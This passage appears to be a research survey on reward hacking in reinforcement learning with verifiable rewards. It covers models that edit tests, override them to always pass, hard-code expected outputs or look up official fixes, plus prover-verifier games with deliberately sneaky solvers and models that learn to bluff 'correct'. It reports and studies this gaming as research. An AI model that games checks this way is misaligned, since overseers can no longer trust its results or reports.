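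With the extensional verifier, the model's scores on the two checks stayed close until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the isomorphic one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Both verifiers accept every real rule, so the difference must come from how they treat lists. The two scores agreed early on, so the model rarely wrote lists at the start. This is good evidence that this kind of checker can cause the drift, although it comes from one small model and a single run with each verifier. It makes the same explanation more plausible for GPT-5 mini and nano, but it can't show that OpenAI trained them with such a checker.

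### Programs that pass three tests

Code is a more important case because many models train on programming problems with incomplete tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how gaps in the tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing its design and criterion for success before collecting the data.

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests for each exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these exercises, rewarding one set of models for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Each set had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored both sets on 292 other exercises, using the extra tests for both.

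The models trained on the weak tests did almost as well as the others, trailing by 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the interval's upper bound was about half that.

This is a real negative result, and the scoring makes it more convincing because the final tests were of the kind that the second set had trained on. However, the margin of 0.75 points was wide. Training improved the models by only about two points overall, so a loss of that size would have been more than a third of the gain.

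The weak tests did reward bad programs. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and in the last quarter 15.2% did, a difference small enough to be noise. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. The stricter reward therefore also excluded some good programs, which may have hidden part of the benefit of better tests.

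In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. Yet the share of false positives did not grow. Zhang also found no growth in two other small models, or in fresh copies of those two trained for 800 steps. For one of them, a Llama model, the 800-step run could not rule out a rise of a few percentage points.

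A likely reason is that these programs had no trick in common. They were real attempts at the exercises, with bugs that three tests missed. Zhang found 55 wrong programs for the exercise that produced them most persistently, and all 55 were different. Learning to write one of them doesn't help a model on the next exercise, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle and requires no understanding of it. The tests were also accepting mistakes that the models already made before training. On 9 of the 11 exercises Zhang examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted programs as among the trained model's.

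The errors can also be predicted before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated strongly with the share of false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). On exercises that this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

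Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes a similar check that requires no model. A program generates wrong answers on purpose and feeds them to the verifier. One deliberately sloppy code verifier, which also accepted programs that only printed the expected text, passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0. The final result covers only the kinds of mistake Ray thought to generate.

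### When a model can edit the test

A model that can edit the tests has a more general trick available. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment built around a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, for example, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The model receives one file with the problem and a blank for the expression, and a second file with the test, and it can edit both.

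The proxy reward, which the model trains on, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which Khalifa and colleagues use only for measurement, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A model can earn the proxy reward without solving the problem in two ways. It can change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, which is equivalent to a theorem prover altering its theorem, or it can tamper with the test by making it always return `True`.

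Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target to one it could reach.

Most of the others became vulnerable after fine-tuning, a common step before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions, kept those that passed the test, and fine-tuned the models on them. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes overrode the test when it was stuck. The models rarely cheated straight after fine-tuning, but several learned to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96%, almost always by overriding the test as o4-mini had done, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

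When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, its best result under any condition. So for this model, the drift required both a flawed reward and a few examples of how to exploit it.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game but varied the reward and kept the examples fixed, with cheats in 10% of them. A model trained on the proxy reward soon learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward for resembling the examples made the model almost as accurate as one trained on the true reward, with very little cheating. It probably helped that nine in ten examples were honest.

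The habit can spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded the expected outputs rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. A language model classified the programs, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. Training on the number game had not rewarded hard-coding, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a single exploit.

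Penalising cheats also worked. Every cheat in the game involves editing a file, so comparing files can detect it. Deducting between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward when the model cheated kept the cheating rate below 20%, and larger deductions worked better. Telling the model not to touch the tests suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter version of that instruction reduced the success rate to zero.

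### When reward rises and correctness falls

These training runs ended differently, and Moya and colleagues give a condition that separates them. Correctness is again p(1 − q), where p is the probability of acceptance and q the share of accepted answers that are false positives. If p and q change at the rates ṗ and q̇, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇

Moya and colleagues study an idealised form of training in which reward never falls. They prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment, the loss from more false positives among accepted answers, pq̇, is greater than the gain from more accepted answers, (1 − q)ṗ.

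Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 48% of all answers are correct. Each training step raises p, the share of answers accepted, by 0.01, which by itself would add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the share that are correct.

| Rise in q per step | Gain, (1 − q)ṗ | Loss, pq̇ | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0 | +0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 | +0.002 |
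| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.012 | −0.004 |

The reward curve looks the same in all three rows. Zhang's runs resemble the first row, because q stayed roughly constant while acceptance rose, so correctness had to rise too. In Helff and colleagues' extensional run, correctness levelled off while reward climbed, so the gain and the loss were about equal. Some of the models in *Countdown-Code* even stopped producing correct solutions that they had been able to find.

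The condition describes the outcome but doesn't predict it, because applying it requires knowing q. Moya and colleagues also identify two influences on q's growth. First, false positives contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a large share tends to grow. The second influence is how the model represents its answers. If the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour false positives over correct answers, q grows faster. If those changes work against false positives, q can shrink. They may work against buggy programs, since a model that becomes better at programming makes fewer bugs, but nobody has measured this in Zhang's models.

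### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the verifier's verdicts can be guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct answers. If the verifier accepts two answers, one right and one wrong, switching which one is right changes neither the verdicts nor the adjustment. An adjustment that helps in the first case therefore does harm in the second.

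Moya and colleagues' remedy uses audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. The audits give a direction for changing the model that makes the known false positives less likely. Following it without modification can also make similar correct answers less likely, and in one of their simulations both false positives and correct answers became rarer at first. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, as their proof assumes, any probability the correction takes from false positives must then go to correct answers.

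The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every false positive the model might produce and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward. In their digit experiment, auditing a random quarter of accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them. But most false positives there came from copying the same kind of hint, so auditing one gave information about the rest. With Zhang's 55 different bugs, a partial audit would probably achieve less.

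### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often already trained models exploit tests, without training them further. It uses existing programming tasks, with the tests altered to conflict with the written description. In one version, a single test requires a wrong output, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, an added test contradicts an existing one. The model is instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes violates those instructions.

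On tasks with one wrong test, GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from large projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained puzzles. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. To pass, the Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including objects that count as equal to anything and functions that return a different answer each time they are called.

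Much of this cheating depends on how the prompt is worded. On LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the prompt that encouraged it most, and 1% of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. The loosest prompt asks the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a model that chooses the tests is still following half of its instructions. On SWE-bench tasks, better wording mattered less, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting it ask for human help reduced the rate further, to 9%.

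The reward a model expects also affects how often it games tests. *Why do models task game* asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a function that identifies prime numbers and gave it six tests, one of which wrongly required the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model could read the script that calculated its score. It hard-coded the wrong answer more often when the script gave credit only for passing all six tests than when passing five earned five-sixths of the credit. The model received no further training, so it was responding to the scoring rule in the script.

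Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead a model to repair the test and openly report it, which is hardly cheating. They tested newer models on tasks that look possible. In their software tasks, the model must fix a bug from its description. The project's history contains the official fix, and looking for it counts as cheating. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never looked for it. Claude Fable 5.1 did on 10% of tasks, Grok 4.7 on 15% and Kimi K3 on 53%.

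*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also reports low rates of unearned passes for recent models. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, it classed 29 of 104 results from the older GPT-5.1 Codex as unearned, compared with 4 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra and none of 36 for Claude Fable 5.1.

A model that rarely cheats on one test can cheat often on another. GPT-5.6 Sol had 2 unearned passes in 104 on SWE-Bench Pro. But when METR, an independent evaluator, gave it a different set of software tasks, it cheated more than any public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the official fix in Phan and colleagues' software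 tasks, but it cheated in every one of their office-work tasks, where the temptation was a competitor's finished document.

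## Mathematics solutions graded by answer matching or by a weaker model

When a model writes its mathematics in ordinary prose, training often checks only whether the final answer matches an answer key, which is much simpler than Lean's check. This check gives no credit for progress on a problem the model can't yet solve, so training might neglect hard problems. The check also doesn't cover the reasoning before the final answer, which might get worse while the answers improve.

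### Where the learning signal goes

Under GRPO, a group of eight solutions teaches the model nothing if all are wrong or all are right. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups contain a success. At 50%, 99.2% of groups contain both outcomes.

The size of the update also depends on p. When rewards are mean-centred but not divided by the standard deviation, the update from a group with k right solutions out of 8 is (k/8)(1 − k/8) times the difference between two directions, one that makes the right solutions more likely and one that makes the wrong ones more likely. The average of this factor over many groups is proportional to p(1 − p).

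| Success rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Average factor, relative to a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 4% |

A problem at 1% therefore gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight of one at 50%. Restoring the division raises this only to about an eighteenth.

The gradient gives as little weight to problems the model almost always solves as to problems it almost never solves. The model does not choose this weighting, since it neither picks its training problems nor has access to its success rates. Learning to decline hard questions is different, because it changes the model's answers.

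One response is to train on problems with a success rate near 50%. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small models, giving each method the same number of generated tokens. The filter predicted the model's success rate on each of 24 candidate problems and mostly selected those nearest 50% for training. It improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another, but produced no significant gain on the other four from the same pool of problems.

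The filter helped mainly when the model was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, so aiming for a 50% success rate meant choosing easier ones. When Singh and colleagues aimed for 25% instead, the gain disappeared on both models, which suggests that it did not come from giving hard problems more attention. Favouring problems of middling difficulty can be an efficient use of a small budget, though most of the benefit was faster early improvement. On the model with the larger gain, doubling the budget cut the lead from 1.9 points to 0.5.

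A hint can help a model solve problems it never solves alone. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports a test on 98 such problems, where the model was also given a simpler subproblem drawn from the hard problem's solution. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. This shows that a model can fail a problem in all eight attempts of a group and still be able to solve it with a small hint. Because the subproblem gives away part of the method, the result doesn't show that the model could now solve these problems unaided.

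### Does training shrink the set of solvable problems?

Small updates alone would barely change the model's success rate on hard problems. But updates from other problems change the same network, so the model could lose solutions it used to find occasionally. Researchers check for this loss with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

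Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

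| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms, which used GRPO's scores from step 150, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on test problems. The narrowing therefore looks more like an effect of long training than an immediate effect of grading by answers.

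Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and that training only made it easier to sample. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

### Lucky answers

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Because of this risk, Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. After removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. This shows that the base model wasn't only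 guessing, but six problems are too few to settle how the two models compare.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. When only answers were graded, the base model again caught up with enough attempts. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. Its lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike those in the training data.

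An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and with 1,024 attempts per problem even a small error rate can matter. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution. They also checked by hand some problems where it had rejected every solution with a right answer, and they agreed with the rejections. This makes it unlikely that the judge was simply biased against the base model, but the hand check doesn't cover flawed solutions that the judge accepted.

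Wen and colleagues also explain why grading only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, flawed reasoning with probability b, and a share c of solutions are sound. With mean-centred rewards, sound solutions have an average advantage of (1 − c)(a − b), and flawed ones −c(a − b). Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it is more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer. The same arithmetic favoured weak answers over full attempts in the invented group of eight, but here the better approach is also more likely to pass.

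Yue and colleagues found that trained coding models fell behind their starting models when given many attempts, while Wen and colleagues found that two others stayed ahead of the model they started from. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, because passing a set of tests by luck is very hard. The training recipe and the starting model evidently matter, so neither result holds for RLVR in general.

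Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They found that training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to widen the range of problems the model could solve, but training on them for too long made it forget easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a subject familiar to the model, whereas the model has little to forget in an unfamiliar one. They saw the same forgetting in a small image classifier, where they controlled how often each kind of image appeared in training before reinforcement learning.

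### Solutions the model no longer starts

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where the variety disappears. They used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older method related to GRPO, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 test problems.

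| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model first found more solutions and then lost most of the variety it had gained. By the end, it failed to solve 36% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but it still solved more problems than before training, when fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. Whether training narrowed the model depends on which earlier checkpoint the final model is compared with. Zhou and Li describe the rise in pass@1 after step 50 as more than fiftyfold, but their figures show a rise of less than sixfold.

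Most of the variety disappeared at the first step. Training made the model much less likely to choose some valid openings, such as "4 ×", even though it became better at finishing solutions that began with them. For these openings, the trained model completed a solution only 1.8% of the time when left to itself. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, it succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same help.

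They recovered some of the variety by blending the later layers of the trained network with those from step 50, which raised the share of valid solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in 14 of 15 comparisons. There, a different remedy, replay, restored variety without reducing accuracy and increased the share of groups that gave the model something to learn from.

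A higher pass@1 is an improvement for someone who asks for one answer, even if pass@256 falls. The loss matters more for someone who can make many attempts, and for further training, which can only reinforce solutions that the model still samples. This evidence therefore supports the claim that models lose range during long training, but it is weaker evidence that they drift toward answers that are easy to certify, since the answers people usually see became more accurate.

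Much of this work uses Qwen models, which can improve whether or not the reward is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The random rewards amplified habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Random rewards often did not help Llama and OLMo models, so a result on Qwen alone may not hold for other models.

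### What happens to the reasoning

A model that reasons correctly on AIME may not reason usefully elsewhere. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured two properties of the reasoning that models write before answering.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, then

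CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model is already committed to its answer before it starts reasoning, CIR is near zero. However, a long double-check after an early solution would also lower the score, so a low CIR doesn't always mean that the reasoning was useless.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning makes sense without the question. The researchers remove the final answer from the text, then ask another model, GPT-4o mini, for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the replies don't have to be correct.

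Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, CIR had fallen on 19 of them and SR on 17. On a puzzle about transforming matrices, for example, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer the same puzzles without reasoning. Where reasoning-trained models had ended with low scores on both measures, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one score was high, reasoning was about 18 points more accurate. The reward apparently let the reasoning get worse where the model didn't need it. That makes the answers harder to check, but the grading did not require checkable reasoning.

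There were two effective remedies. On eight puzzles with scores near zero, a little fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model raised both measures during later reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, SR ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without any. The other remedy needs no examples and adds SR or CIR to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + SR (or CIR)

This improved the reasoning and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, which is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the rewarded measure.

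The combined reward also has loopholes. Since SR ignores correctness, a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning can earn a reward of 1, the same as a right answer with unclear reasoning. A model could also raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, which would let the second model solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

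### Answers without a box

A small change in how a program reads the answer can also change what the model writes. Mathematics prompts often ask for the final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the default checker looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the solution if there was no box, and some models gradually stopped using the box.

The researchers counted a model as having drifted when its accuracy was more than 10 points higher under this lenient checker than under one that accepted only boxed answers. This happened in up to 49 of the 408 evaluations in one study. When they trained with the strict checker instead, it happened in none of 2,196 evaluations, and accuracy was no lower.

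The lenient checker gave no extra reward for boxing the answer, so training did nothing to preserve the habit. Leaving out the box may even have helped when solutions ran close to the length limit. This drift did little harm to the mathematics, since an answer can be correct without a box. But it could distort a comparison between two training methods if only one of them led models to drop the box.

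### Writing for a weaker checker

Training can reward clarity directly, whereas grading only answers may give a model no reason to write clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded clarity in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower at judging them and made nearly twice as many errors. The contractors also judged solutions from the model before this training, so the result is good evidence that training on answers alone made the solutions harder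 to check.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
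3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly reaches five times 9 but gives the answer as 36. One from the third round wrongly makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then follows correct steps from there to get 75. Once a verifier has trained on such mistakes, the sneaky prover needs new ones to fool it. The helpful prover must write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from the sneaky ones.

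### The cost in accuracy

By the end of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. But according to OpenAI, the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

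Some of the tax may come from the reward they used. It starts from the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role. In the helpful role, it works like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 above average | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 above average | −0.5 |
| Right or wrong | At or below average | −1 |

A wrong but fairly convincing solution therefore earns more than a right but unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because one that put correctness first worked less well. They suspect that under the correctness-first reward the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role without checking the mathematics.

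Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This is a clear case of drift, since the solutions became more convincing while most of them were wrong. After several rounds of training on such solutions, some verifiers remained reliable for thousands of steps, but the researchers found no clear evidence that people could judge the resulting solutions better.

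The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have helped in both cases.

The evidence on human checkers is fairly strong for this narrow task. The main study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The evidence that people also had more trouble with later sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

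### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this with much smaller models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions for a verifier and was penalized for changing the final answer.

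| System | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the accuracy. The ordinary game's low score may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs. Kim and Lee point out that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could also explain much of the gap.

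The paper did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. The question matters most for the 43% of problems that the system got wrong. On those problems, the translator has to present the solver's wrong answer, and the reward does not consistently favor making the error visible. Among translations that score above average, the less convincing ones get a higher reward, but all of them get a higher reward than any translation that scores below average. The error could therefore be harder to spot in a tidy translation than in the solver's original working.

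## Bug finding when only one of two verdicts can be checked

A model that reviews code can support the verdict "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail, but it usually has no certificate for the verdict "correct".

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how the reward for each verdict affects which one a model learns to give. When the reward for evidence was too small, their models came to call nearly every program correct. When it was too large, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

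### A verdict with evidence and a verdict without

In the code task, the model receives a short description and a Python function. One description asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises by d each time:

```
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d
    return tn
```

The formula should use n − 1. The model can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, such as `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`. The checker runs this call on the function and on a correct reference solution, gets 7 and 9, and accepts the counterexample because the results differ. The model can instead answer CORRECT and give no evidence.

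Three numbers describe the model's situation:

- b is the reward for answering CORRECT, whether or not the program is correct.
- r is the reward for answering BUGGY with a valid counterexample. An invalid one earns nothing.
- p is the chance that the counterexample is valid when the model calls a buggy program BUGGY.

Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when the model answers CORRECT on a buggy program, and an attempt when it answers BUGGY and offers a counterexample. Honesty is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy. These terms describe the answers and need not imply intent to deceive.

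Half of the programs are reference solutions from MBPP, and the other half are copies with one change that makes them fail a hidden test. Running the hidden tests would expose every bug, but the reward deliberately skips them and credits every CORRECT verdict. Each buggy program therefore stands in for one whose bug the tests would miss. Ordinary training would have some tests, which would make bluffing less rewarding. If they caught nine bugs in ten, calling a buggy program CORRECT would earn only 0.1b on average.

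Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logical language, because a program can generate as many problems as needed and check the answers exactly. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. Suppose the facts are A and B, and the rules are "C if A and B" and "D if C". Then D is derivable, and a proof lists the steps. If the second rule is instead "D if E", D is underivable, and the certificate is a list of everything that follows (A, B and C). The checker confirms that the rules add nothing to the list and that D is not on it.

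The reward imitates the code task by giving b for DERIVABLE even without a valid proof. DERIVABLE therefore corresponds to CORRECT, and UNDERIVABLE to BUGGY. The one difference is that a valid proof of a derivable goal receives 1, whereas CORRECT never receives more than b.

### Comparing the two payments

On a buggy program, a bluff earns b every time and an attempt earns pr on average. If a group of n answers contains k bluffs, its expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from each payment gives the expected advantages:

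- bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

In every group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1. Chow's rule for when a classifier should abstain uses the same comparison.

One of the Datalog models has p = 0.77, and b is 0.6. The table shows what happens in a group of eight with two bluffs and six attempts.

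| r | Average reward for an attempt | pr/b | Bluff's advantage | Attempt's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.478 | 0.80 | +0.091 | −0.030 |
| 0.779 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.831 | 0.640 | 1.07 | −0.030 | +0.010 |

In the top row, a valid certificate earns slightly more than a bluff, but 23% of attempts earn nothing, so training favours bluffing. The invented group of weak answers and full attempts was the special case where r = b.

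Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the division would move the threshold. Suppose all six attempts in the top row happen to be valid. The rewards then differ by only 0.021, but the division would give the attempts an advantage of +0.58 and the bluffs −1.73, the same as if r were 6. They calculate that for this model the threshold would fall to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model with the division to test this.

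### The pull from correct programs

The comparison so far covers only buggy programs. On a correct program no counterexample can be valid, so BUGGY earns nothing and CORRECT earns b. Training rightly favours CORRECT on these programs. But the same network produces the verdicts for both kinds of program, so the update also makes CORRECT more likely on buggy ones.

Suppose the model is equally undecided about buggy and correct programs, and every update shifts its verdict on all programs by the same amount. Each buggy program pushes the verdict toward BUGGY in proportion to pr − b, and each correct program pushes it away in proportion to b. The net push is toward BUGGY, and honesty rises at first, only if pr/b is greater than 2.

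Bottman and Oblomkov's general condition for a training step to raise honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b)

The terms have the following meanings:

- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct programs respectively. If it answers BUGGY with probability h, a program adds h(1 − h), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and zero for a certain verdict.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task it equals b.
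- s measures how strongly updates from correct programs affect verdicts on buggy ones, compared with updates from other buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate it from the model's gradients.
- p̃ is the success rate, with more weight on programs about which the model is undecided.

For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, W_o/W_t is 1.04 and s is 0.89, so κ is about 0.92. Its p̃ (0.67) is a little below p (0.735), so honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b exceeds about 2.1, close to the simple estimate of 2.

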